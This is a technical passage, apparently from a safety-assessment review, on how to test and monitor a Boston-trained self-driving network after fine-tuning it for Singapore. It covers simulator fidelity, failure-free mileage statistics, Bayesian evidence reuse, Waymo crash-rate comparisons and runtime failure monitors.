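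Neural reconstruction partly solves that problem. Software such as HUGSIM builds a three-dimensional model of a street from recorded images, then renders it from new positions. The new views are most reliable near the original route. Further away, they include surfaces that no camera recorded, which the software has to estimate. Each street needs its own recording, so engineers can't reconstruct a Singapore junction from Boston data.

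A generative world model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of video to generate the next camera images, given what the car does. It needs no recording of the particular street, so in principle it could generate a Singapore junction that no test car has visited. The TeraSim-World project (2025) uses a world model called Cosmos-Drive to create scenarios anywhere in the world. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* warns that such models may be inaccurate in cities missing from their training data, although it does not test this.

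Qian and colleagues' image generator gives indirect evidence, because imitating Boston's appearance closed only part of the gap in detection scores. That experiment measured how useful the images were for training, and images can help training without being accurate enough for a safety test.

A better check would be to take recorded Singapore scenes that were not used to train the world model, generate an artificial version of each, and run the fine-tuned network on both. Engineers could then count the scenes where the network passes in one version and fails in the other. The most serious disagreements are those where it fails only in the real scene, because testing only in simulation would miss these failures.

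### Training and testing in the same simulator

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* uses simulation both to adapt a driving policy and to test it. Its method, NOMAD, starts with a policy that imitates human drivers in 3,200 Boston scenarios. A program places vehicles on a map of Singapore and gives each one a speed and a goal. Copies of the policy control all the vehicles and learn by trial and error, gaining 1 point for reaching the goal and losing 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A penalty keeps the policy close to the original so that it still drives somewhat like a human.

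In 800 recorded Singapore scenarios held out from training, the unadapted Boston policy reached its goal 42 per cent of the time. After training with NOMAD, it did so 87 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on which stage of training the researchers tested. Off-road failures fell from 36.0 to 0.9 per cent of episodes, and collision failures fell from 3.9 to 0.7 per cent. A policy that imitated drivers in 3,200 Singapore scenarios reached its goal 55 per cent of the time.

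The local map was important, since the same kind of training on Boston scenarios helped much less in Singapore. Driving on the left explains little of the original difficulty. When the researchers mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic kept right, the unadapted policy's success rate rose only from 42 to 44 per cent.

These results are good evidence that practice on a local map helps, but they don't show that the policy drives safely. An episode succeeds if the vehicle gets within a set distance of its goal in nine seconds, and vehicles carry on after a collision, so one could hit another and still succeed. The policy also receives the positions of vehicles and lanes directly instead of camera images, so the test can't show whether an end-to-end network would recognise a motorcycle.

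The researchers kept the training scenes separate from the test scenes. A classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly, partly because vehicles were typically 124 metres from their nearest neighbour in the generated scenes and 27 metres in the recorded ones. The researchers also tested whether the policy worked only among copies of itself. It did equally well among copies from independent training runs. Its success rate fell among vehicles that only followed their recorded paths, but remained far higher than the unadapted policy's.

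None of this checks the simulator itself. Training and testing took place in GPUDrive, where a vehicle moves exactly as the policy commands, within fixed limits. If the simulator allowed a car to turn or stop more sharply than a real one could, the policy could learn to rely on this and score higher in the test as a result. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* does not claim that its policies are ready for the road and calls for tests in more realistic simulators.

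The recorded test scenes exposed a gap in the training scenes. The maps do not mark kerbside parking, so the program rarely placed parked cars at the kerb. In a recorded scene with a row of parked cars, the policy drove so cautiously that it failed to reach its goal in time. A test that used only generated scenes would probably have missed this gap.

NOMAD also needs some local data. The researchers estimated traffic density from Singapore recordings and used the highest recorded starting speeds in place of speed limits, although they suggest that traffic sensors and posted limits could provide this information. Measuring realism also requires data on human driving in Singapore, because the score depends on how closely the policy's speeds, distances and road position match those of local drivers.

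That score also depends on the city. Human drivers' paths score 0.858 in Singapore and 0.831 in Boston. The most realistic adapted policies average about 0.77 in Singapore and 0.74 in Boston, which is about 90 per cent of the human score in each city. Most of the difference between the policies' averages therefore comes from the cities rather than from better adaptation to Singapore.

### A measure of fidelity for failure rates

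Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario-based testing lacks the statistical foundation needed for a safety claim. It has no agreed rule for when to stop, no general way to calculate the remaining risk, and no accepted way to account for the simulator's errors. They add that most statistical studies concern particular scenarios rather than the full range of operating conditions. They propose making the failure probability per scenario the central quantity and asking how well a simulator estimates it.

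They call their measure Risk Estimation Fidelity. Let r be the failure rate measured on the road and s the rate measured in simulation. A simulator meets the standard if

Pr(|s − r| < ε) > 1 − α,

where ε is the largest acceptable difference and α is a small probability of error. The difference between s and r has three parts: sampling error in the simulation, sampling error on the road, and the simulator's own bias. More simulated runs reduce only the sampling error in the simulation.

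In one worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4 per cent. The simulator must come within 2 percentage points of the road result with 95 per cent confidence.

| Simulator | Runs | Near misses | Confidence that the difference is within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,000 | 45 (2.25%) | 83% |
| Original, more runs | 4,000 | 102 (2.55%) | 91% |
| Improved | 2,000 | 58 (2.90%) | just over 95% |

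The improved simulator passes, and 50,000 further runs give a near-miss rate between 2.7 and 3.0 per cent. That narrow interval applies only to the simulator; the measured rate on the road was 3.4 per cent. If engineers add the permitted error of 2 points, the upper limit for the road is about 5 per cent. The 500 road scenarios alone give the same limit, so on this cautious reading the 50,000 simulated runs have not strengthened the claim about the road.

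Zhao and colleagues offer the example as a demonstration and describe its limits. Similar failure rates can come from different failures. The method also treats false failures in simulation and missed real ones as equally bad, although missed failures are far more dangerous. When failures are very rare, a small road sample will usually contain none, so a simulator that also produces none would appear to match the road perfectly, even if it left out all motorcycles in Singapore.

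They suggest combining the test results with evidence about the simulator's physics and how its developers built it, but leave the method to future work. Betschinske and colleagues found no alternative that could fully replace road testing. They expect some dependence on it to remain even if scenario-based testing improves, because engineers need road data to check whether their scenarios are complete.

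## How much failure-free driving is enough?

The more a fine-tuned network drives in Singapore without a failure, the lower the limit engineers can put on its failure rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenarios, they need about 30,000 scenarios without a failure. The old network's driving in Boston can reduce that number only if engineers have good reason to believe that the new network is at least as safe in Singapore as the old one was in Boston.

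### The zero-failure formula

Let p be the highest acceptable failure probability per scenario. A network that fails with probability p gets through one scenario with probability 1 − p, and through n independent scenarios with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. For p = 1 in 10,000, n is exactly 29,956 scenarios. If a test car meets 20 scenarios an hour, ten cars driving eight hours a day could finish in 19 days. For p = 1 in a million, the same cars would need more than five years.

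A network whose failure rate is above the limit, p, has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test, but this doesn't mean that a network that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being safe enough. Networks that are safe enough also often fail. One with a true failure rate of half the limit has only a 22 per cent chance of passing. For a 90 per cent chance, its failure rate must be about a thirtieth of the limit.

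*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the formula to road deaths, counting miles instead of scenarios. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

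Less serious events take far less driving to assess because they are more common. There were 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, would be enough. But a real fleet will have some crashes, so these figures are minimums.

### What one failure does

If the test produces k failures, engineers add up the probabilities of seeing 0, 1, and so on up to k failures at the limit p, and require the total to be at most 5 per cent. For one failure, the condition is

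(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

which gives n of about 4.74/p instead of 3/p.

| Failures or deaths in the test | Scenarios needed, limit of 1 in 10,000 | Miles needed, limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 275 million |
| 1 | 47,400 | 435 million |
| 2 | 63,000 | 578 million |
| 10 | 170,000 | 1.56 billion |

Engineers must decide how many failures to allow before the test begins. If they plan 30,000 scenarios but extend the test to 47,400 after seeing one failure, a network whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has two chances to pass. This raises its total probability of passing from 5 to 7.6 per cent.

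A serious failure usually leads the company to change the network. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) points out that such a redesign could make the earlier data obsolete. The team would then need another 30,000 scenarios for the new version instead of 17,400 more for the old one.

Claims that go beyond matching human drivers need much more driving. In a report published by RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which 96 people would die. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) says RAND estimated that showing a 20 per cent improvement over human drivers would take 5 billion miles, but objects that such calculations use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes.

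The objection to the normal approximation is correct when there are few deaths. For one death in 243 million miles, the approximation gives an upper limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the same as the human rate, but the exact limit is 1.95. The approximation is much better at 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths. Kalra and Paddock recommend it only for more than 30 failures, and they did not use it to calculate their 275-million-mile figure.

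### Assumptions behind the formula

The formula assumes that the test driving resembles the driving the car will do later. Suppose that smoke haze affects 1 per cent of driving in Singapore, and the network fails in 1 of 100 hazy scenarios and never otherwise, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A random sample of 30,000 scenarios from the whole year would include about 300 hazy ones and have a 95 per cent chance of revealing a failure. If all 30,000 came from three clear weeks, they would reveal none.

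The scenarios must also be independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call this assumption "only approximate, at best" for successive decisions by the same car. Repeated encounters with the same roadworks, like frames from a single drive, provide less evidence than the same number of independent scenarios.

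Someone also has to recognise each failure. Test cars usually have a safety driver, who may take over before anything happens. Engineers then have to work out from the recordings whether the car would have crashed, and the answer depends on a model of what other road users would have done. Salako and Muhammad also show that a log that gives only the total number of failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when engineers try to interpret it cautiously. For example, four mistakes by a safety monitor could be four false alarms or four missed dangers.

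Counting takeovers instead of failures doesn't solve the problem. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) notes that safety drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger that passes without harm. Drivers may pay less attention as the car improves. A falling takeover rate doesn't show that the latest version is safer, because any single update can make the car worse.

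Finally, the network has to stay the same throughout the test. Zhao and colleagues describe one possible exception. If a separate safety system catches most of the network's mistakes, the failure rate of the whole car may stay roughly constant when the network changes. They call this only a first approximation, because a changed network makes different mistakes, and the safety system may be worse at catching them.

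Fine-tuning a Boston network for Singapore breaks two of these assumptions, because both the network and the driving change. Failure-free scenarios in Boston therefore limit R_S(f), the old network's failure rate there, but not R_T(f′), the fine-tuned network's failure rate in Singapore. The simplest rule is to restart the count of failure-free scenarios from zero, but that may waste useful evidence, since the new network keeps much of what the old one learned.

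### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference can combine test driving with other evidence. Engineers start with a prior, a probability distribution expressing their beliefs about the failure rate before the test, and update it with the results. But when the test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete distribution for the failure rate of a new driving system.

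Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partly specified prior. In Zhao and colleagues' version, engineers state their confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, an ambitious engineering target, and a failure rate p_l that no car could go below, for example because tyres sometimes burst. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

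With no failures, it is easy to see what the worst prior looks like. Failure-free driving favours low failure rates. The worst prior therefore puts the whole of the "safe" probability θ at ε, the highest rate it allows, where the driving supports it least. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above the required limit p, where an unsafe car would be hardest to expose. After n failure-free miles, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

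θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For 95 per cent confidence, n is approximately

ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues take the human death rate as the limit p and set the target ε a hundred times lower. With 90 per cent prior confidence (θ) that the car meets the target, it needs to drive 69 million miles without a death, about a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With θ at 10 per cent it needs 476 million miles, and at 95 per cent it would need no test driving. The method is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for θ.

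Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple safety system that engineers can verify separately. The braking component described earlier is an example. But if fine-tuning has changed the perception system it relies on, evidence about the component from before the fine-tuning does not justify 90 per cent confidence in the whole car. The method also cannot support any limit lower than ε, however far the car drives.

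A single death raises the required mileage far more here than in the zero-failure calculation. For a limit of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles and 90 per cent prior confidence, the formula requires about 186 million miles with no deaths. With one death, Zhao and colleagues report a requirement of 3.88 billion miles, about 21 times as much. After a death, the worst prior changes to one that puts the "safe" probability at p_l, where the car is almost perfect. A death would be nearly impossible for such a car, so it is strong evidence that the car is not safe.

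Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different purpose. The prior that gives the lowest confidence that the failure rate is below a limit differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, and swapping them makes the result too optimistic.

### Counting miles from another city or version

The 2020 paper extends the method to two unknown failure rates, one before and one after a change such as a new city or a new software version. Engineers state their confidence θ that the old rate met the target ε and their confidence φ that the new rate is no worse than the old one. If there have been no failures, the worst prior contains three possibilities.

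| Possibility | Old failure rate | New failure rate | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | ε | ε | θ + φ − 1 |
| Both unsafe | just above p | just above p | 1 − θ |
| Safe only before the change | p_l, almost zero | just above p | 1 − φ |

Failure-free driving before the change makes "both unsafe" less likely. But only driving after the change can rule out "safe only before the change", because a car that the change made unsafe would also have had a perfect record before it.

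Suppose the car drove 69 million miles without a death before the change, and θ is 90 per cent. The number of further miles needed after the change for 95 per cent confidence depends on φ.

| Confidence φ that the change made nothing worse | New miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the engineers are certain that the change did no harm, the old miles count in full. With a doubt of 1 per cent, the car needs 19 million miles of new driving. At 80 per cent, it needs more than the 69 million miles it needed originally. Zhao and colleagues explain that the original assessment could rely on 90 per cent confidence in the engineering target, whereas after the change the engineers can rely only on the weaker claim that the new rate is probably no worse than the old one.

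More driving before the change can't overcome this doubt. Without new driving, the confidence can never exceed (θ + φ − 1)/θ, which is 78 per cent when θ is 90 per cent and φ is 80 per cent. A very long perfect record can increase the amount of new driving needed, because it suggests that the old system was almost perfect, which is also what "safe only before the change" assumes.

Zhao and colleagues consider a new city and a new version separately, but fine-tuning a Boston network for Singapore involves both. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent confident that Singapore is no harder than Boston for the old network, and 90 per cent confident that fine-tuning did not make the network worse in Singapore. Their confidence that both are true could be as low as 80 per cent, which corresponds to the 170-million-mile case.

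### A change of season

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this approach to scenarios instead of miles. In its example, one car drives in one city, first in autumn and winter and then in spring and summer. The required limit is 1 failure in 1,000 scenarios, and the engineering target is 1 in 10,000. The engineers are 80 per cent confident that the car meets the target in each season, and 90 per cent confident that the summer conditions are no worse than the winter ones. They base the second belief on the share of difficult scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, which falls from 14 to 9 per cent.

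Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the confidence that the car meets the limit is 0.844, ignoring winter driving. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it only to about 0.899, and more winter driving adds very little. These figures are best treated as approximate because the paper omits the proof of its theorem, and the simpler one-variable formula gives 0.827 instead of 0.844 for the summer driving alone.

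By the paper's figures, old driving is worth only about an eighth as much as new driving, even though the case it studies is much easier than a move to Singapore. The car and its software stay the same in that case, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to later work. Salako and Muhammad mention earlier research that covers changed vehicles, but some of those results assume that the change was an improvement.

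After a transfer, "no worse" is the claim most in doubt. In the seasonal example, the engineers can support it by counting rainy days, because rain calls for much the same driving in both seasons. Counting difficult scenarios would provide little evidence about Singapore, where a right turn that was easy in Boston crosses oncoming traffic. Boston-trained planners usually scored worse in Singapore than in Boston, so the claim could be true only if fine-tuning made up the whole loss. Engineers can find out only by testing the fine-tuned network in Singapore, which is the testing they hoped to reduce.

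### What driverless fleets have shown

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure the safety of driverless cars accurately until many of them were on the road. One company, Waymo, now has enough driverless mileage for a useful comparison of crash rates.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in four American urban areas from 2021 to 2024. The comparison was difficult mainly because companies had to report even trivial contacts, while about half of all crashes involving human drivers go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would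 have reported it to the police. Of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies, 159 met or might have met that standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

| Urban area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
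| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than the human rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside. Deciding which crashes to count is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted every doubtful Waymo case as a crash, and studies using other methods have reached similar conclusions. This is strong evidence that these cars crashed less often than human drivers on comparable roads.

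Waymo had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but that is too little driving to conclude much about deaths. Human drivers in the same areas would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, with a 33 per cent chance of having none.

### Matching the human benchmark

The human crash rate in Phoenix is almost twice the rate in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco is 35 per cent lower than that of local drivers, but the same rate would appear 66 per cent lower if compared with that of Phoenix drivers. Part of the difference between the two cities' human crash rates may come from reporting rules, since Arizona requires a police report for damage above 300 dollars and California for damage above 1,000 dollars.

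The mix of cities can also distort a pooled comparison. San Francisco accounts for 32 per cent of Waymo's miles but only 12 per cent of the human miles. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there lowers the number of crashes expected at the human rate from 203 to 192. Waymo's crash rate is then 67 per cent below the human rate instead of 68 per cent, so the distortion is small here.

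Road type matters for the same reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that people have 4 crashes per million miles on city streets and 1 on motorways, and drive equally on both, so they average 2.5. A driverless car that uses only city streets and has 3 crashes per million miles would look 20 per cent worse than people, although its crash rate is 25 per cent lower than theirs on the same streets. Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways during the study period, so Teoh and colleagues removed motorway crashes and miles from the human figures.

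The researchers could not fully match the human data to Waymo's driving. Waymo's service area in San Francisco was roughly the city itself, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. Without mileage for each speed limit, nobody can tell how much this difference affects the comparison.

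A test in Singapore would need a benchmark from the same roads, with the same definition of a crash. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would be a poor substitute. It covers every kind of road in the United States and includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile.

### A newly opened city

A crash rate pooled across cities is very weak evidence of safety in a city where the cars have just begun to drive. Austin contributed about 1 per cent of Waymo's miles. With 12 crashes there instead of 2, Waymo's rate in Austin would have been six times the human rate, but its pooled rate would still have been 64 per cent below the human rate.

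Austin's own figures are not much more informative. With two crashes in 555,000 miles, the true crash rate could plausibly be anything from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times as high. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo later starts driving. The results can't show that a different company's camera-based network is safe after fine-tuning.

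The rate of ordinary crashes would not take long to measure in a new city. Suppose people crash as often there as in Austin and the car's true crash rate is 68 per cent lower. After 3.5 million miles, the company would have about a 90 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that its car crashes less often than people do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover that distance in about two months, if the company does not change the network in the meantime.

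## What can be checked while the network drives?

Tests before release measure how often a network fails across many scenarios. A runtime monitor is a program in the car that checks the current scene or plan and raises an alarm if something looks wrong, so that the car can slow down, stop or hand over to a person. It can respond to conditions that the tests missed, such as smoke haze that arrives after testing ends. But it helps only if it detects the danger in time and the car has a safe way to respond, and engineers need further tests to measure how often both happen. Because a monitor can miss dangers, a lack of alarms is not evidence that the network is safe.

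### How monitors work

The simplest monitors check whether the car is still inside its operational design domain. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes one for automated valet parking. The monitor measures fog, rain, light and speed, then combines them with evidence about the training data and tests to estimate how likely the object detector is to work. A decision tree fitted to simulated drives can refine the permitted limits, but engineers have to check the result. In the published example, one rule excludes speeds above 44 km/h, but another allows speeds above 57 km/h in the same conditions if rain stays below a set level.

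Other monitors look for unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far the network's internal features are from those of its training scenes. If feature i has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ over the training scenes, a simple score for a new scene with features zᵢ is

Σ [(zᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ]².

Reconstruction error is another measure of unfamiliarity. A separate network learns to compress and rebuild training images, and a large difference between a new image and its rebuilt version suggests that the image is unlike the training data. Engineers can also record the range of each neuron's values during training and raise an alarm when a value falls outside it. The proof by Cheng and colleagues for a motorway network depends on such a check. The check can miss a scene that produces a new combination of values that are each within range.

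Disagreement among models can also trigger an alarm. Engineers train several networks from different random starting weights, or run one network several times with some neurons randomly switched off (dropout), and compare the plans. But networks trained on the same Boston recordings may all make the same mistake in Singapore.

Rule-based monitors can check whether the planned path overlaps the predicted positions of other road users, or whether the time to collision is too short. These rules are easy to inspect, but they fail if the perception system misses a motorcycle or mispredicts its path.

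### Detection rates and warning time

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of monitor on four planners, including SparseDrive and VAD. It introduces RiskMonitor, a small network that learns from past plans which plans lead to collisions. Its best version uses the planner's tokens and the distances between the planned path and other road users' predicted paths.

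A monitor's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor reaches 1. On the planner UniAD, disagreement under dropout had an AUROC of 0.64, a rule that checks for overlap with predicted positions had 0.79, and the best RiskMonitor had 0.90.

Even that monitor detected only 34 to 54 per cent of collision episodes, depending on the planner, when it was limited to one false alarm every two minutes. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71 to 84 per cent. An episode is a run of plans that would pass within a metre of another road user, so episodes are far more common than actual collisions. An alarm late in an episode also counts as a detection, so the rates don't show how much warning the car would get.

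Xiong and colleagues then let the alarms trigger braking in a closed-loop simulator built from nuScenes scenes. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| Scenario | No monitor | Rule-based check | RiskMonitor, tokens only | RiskMonitor, tokens and distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2 | 81.6 | 43.6 | 55.6 |
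| Vehicle from the side | 70.0 | 16.8 | 30.0 | 14.8 |
| Average | 63.9 | 33.3 | 26.5 | 23.7 |

This is good evidence that an alarm can prevent collisions. But every scenario was dangerous, so the test could not measure the harm from unnecessary braking. Many collisions with oncoming vehicles remained, which is especially relevant to Singapore, where a network that drifts towards the right-hand side of the road would meet traffic head-on.

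A car needs more warning at higher speeds. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, it takes 2.2 seconds to stop from 10 metres per second and 3.8 seconds from 20. A monitor that checks a three-second plan may therefore be too late at the higher speed.

A monitor that looks further ahead can raise more false alarms. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a monitor that rejects plans likely to make a trip impossible to complete. When it looked one step ahead, it reacted too late but wrongly rejected only 1 per cent of plans. It wrongly rejected 11 per cent at six steps, but only 2 per cent at eight. The reported success rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six runs per setting, so this pattern may be due to chance.

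### False alarms at ten checks a second

A low false-alarm rate per check can still produce frequent false alarms. *EvoEye* (2026), a study of monitors for Baidu's Apollo driving software, set thresholds that allowed false alarms on 1 or 5 per cent of frames without an impending collision. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. At 1 per cent, it would raise 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. To average no more than one an hour, the rate per check must be at most 1 in 36,000, or about 0.003 per cent.

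False alarms tend to come in runs, because successive images are nearly identical. If each run lasts two seconds, the 360 alarms make up 18 separate events, which is still about one every three minutes. Requiring three alarms in a row would cut false alarms to about one every 28 hours if the checks were independent, but successive checks usually share the same error. Waiting for three alarms would also delay the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 10 metres per second travels 2 metres.

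A monitor that raises even one false alarm an hour would produce far more false alarms than real ones. If a danger that requires intervention occurs once in 1,000 hours and the monitor detects 90 per cent of such dangers, only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. If each alarm makes the car brake hard, the monitor could cause more rear-end collisions than it prevents.

Current monitors detect little at one false alarm an hour. *BATON* (2026) tested models that predict when control will pass between a human driver and an automated system. At that rate, the models caught between 0 and 28 per cent of handovers, with a median warning of 2 to 3 seconds where they caught any. Predicting handovers differs from predicting failures, but a false alarm is equally disruptive in both. Xiong and colleagues could not test at this rate because their validation set contains only 50 minutes of driving.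 It takes at least three hours of driving without a false alarm to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a monitor averages less than one an hour.

### An unfamiliar scene is not always unsafe

Monitors that measure how unfamiliar a scene is can raise false alarms and miss real dangers. They may flag a bus in unfamiliar colours that the network can plan around well. They may also miss a Singapore junction that looks much like one in Boston but requires the opposite response.

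*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) measured how well unfamiliarity predicts failure for VAD. The study counted a plan as a failure if its L2 error exceeded 2 metres or it added a collision that the human driver had avoided, and 31 per cent of the validation frames met this definition. Scores based on unfamiliar features had AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.53, close to guessing. A network trained to predict failures from the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.90, and adding VAD's internal features did not improve it. Unfamiliarity predicted failures better for a network that draws lane maps, with an AUROC of up to 0.73.

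High scores like 0.90 can also be misleading. Advani and colleagues tested whether monitors could predict when VAD's path would head more than 10 degrees away from the human driver's. The driving command alone scored 0.80, because such errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. Among sharp turns, every monitor scored close to chance. Such a monitor can flag a right turn in Singapore as riskier than driving straight, but it can't identify which right turns will go wrong. For plans that pass within a metre of another road user, the best score was only about 0.71.

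These tests used a VAD trained on nuScenes, which covers both Boston and Singapore, so neither city was new to the network. A monitor fitted to Boston might classify almost every scene as unfamiliar when the network first drives in Singapore.

### Refitting the monitor after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change the features a network computes from the same image. When it does, distances from the old features and the old limits on neuron values no longer show whether a scene is familiar. A monitor trained on the old network's failures is also out of date, because fine-tuning fixes some faults and introduces others. Even a fixed rule about the planned path needs retesting, since it relies on the network's new predictions.

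Engineers should refit the monitor on Singapore scenes that they did not use for fine-tuning, because the network fails too rarely on the fine-tuning scenes to give the monitor enough failures to learn from. They should run the monitor's final test on a third set of scenes.

Updating only the alarm threshold can help, depending on the data used to update it. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) studied monitors for robot-control networks. With a fixed threshold, the monitors raised false alarms in 8 to 23 per cent of successful runs, depending on the set of tasks. Updating the threshold after each successful run kept this rate at 8 to 9 per cent, although it rose to between 19 and 37 per cent when several conditions changed together. In one test, also updating the threshold after failed runs cut false alarms to 0.5 per cent, but the share of failures detected fell from 94 to 29 per cent.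 A car that updates its own threshold therefore needs a reliable way to tell successful drives from failed ones.

### Tests that run throughout operation

Engineers can also monitor the failure rate itself as the cars drive, but repeating an ordinary test would cause too many false alarms. If they tested each week's data separately at the 5 per cent level, a network with a failure rate exactly at the limit would have up to a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks.

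A sequential test controls the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often engineers look at the results. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 scenarios, and engineers want to detect a rise to 1 in 1,000. In Abraham Wald's classical version of the test, they start with a score of 1. Each failure multiplies the score by 0.001/0.0001, or 10, and each scenario without a failure multiplies it by 0.999/0.9999, or about 0.9991. They raise an alarm when the score reaches 20.

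If the failure rate stays at or below the limit, the score does not rise on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. Two failures in the first 1,700 scenarios are enough for an alarm. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 from the start, the alarm comes after about 3,000 scenarios and three failures on average. The test limits how long an unsafe network stays in use, but it can't prevent the failures that trigger the alarm.

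Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a more general test that works for any bounded measure of error. It calculates an upper limit U on the risk before deployment and, after each new result, a lower limit Lₜ on the average risk in operation. The alarm condition is

Lₜ > U + ε,

where ε is the increase that engineers will accept. If the average risk never rises by more than ε, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, which engineers choose in advance. The new results must be independent, but conditions may change over time. For a network moved to Singapore, engineers should calculate U from the fine-tuned network's test there, or use a fixed limit instead.

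Because the test tracks an average, a good early record can delay the alarm. If the failure rate is 2 per cent for 10,000 scenarios and then rises to 6 per cent, the average takes another 3,333 scenarios to reach 3 per cent. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. Engineers then have to judge this method by its average time to a false alarm.

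All these tests require labels showing which scenarios were failures. A driverless car has no human-driven path to compare with its own, so reviewers have to examine the recordings. The labels can arrive late, but that delays the alarm.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the labels with a second model that estimates the first model's errors. They use labelled source data to set a threshold, then track how often the estimates exceed it in operation. Their guarantee against false alarms requires that low-error cases with high estimates are no more common in operation than in the source data. An estimator trained in Boston could break this condition in Singapore by giving high error estimates to unfamiliar scenes that the network handles well. The guarantee does not cover missed alarms, so there may be no alarm if the network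 drives on the wrong side of the road and the estimator gives the mistake a low error estimate.

### Networks that keep adapting

Some methods change the weights during the drive. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* presents P²-TTA, which adjusts scale and offset values in selected layers without labels. The paper reports that P²-TTA changes 0.11 per cent of the weights on average, but its counts give about 0.01 per cent. In UniAD, P²-TTA changes 30,208 of 131.8 million weights. Li and colleagues found that changing so few weights can still greatly alter a planner's paths.

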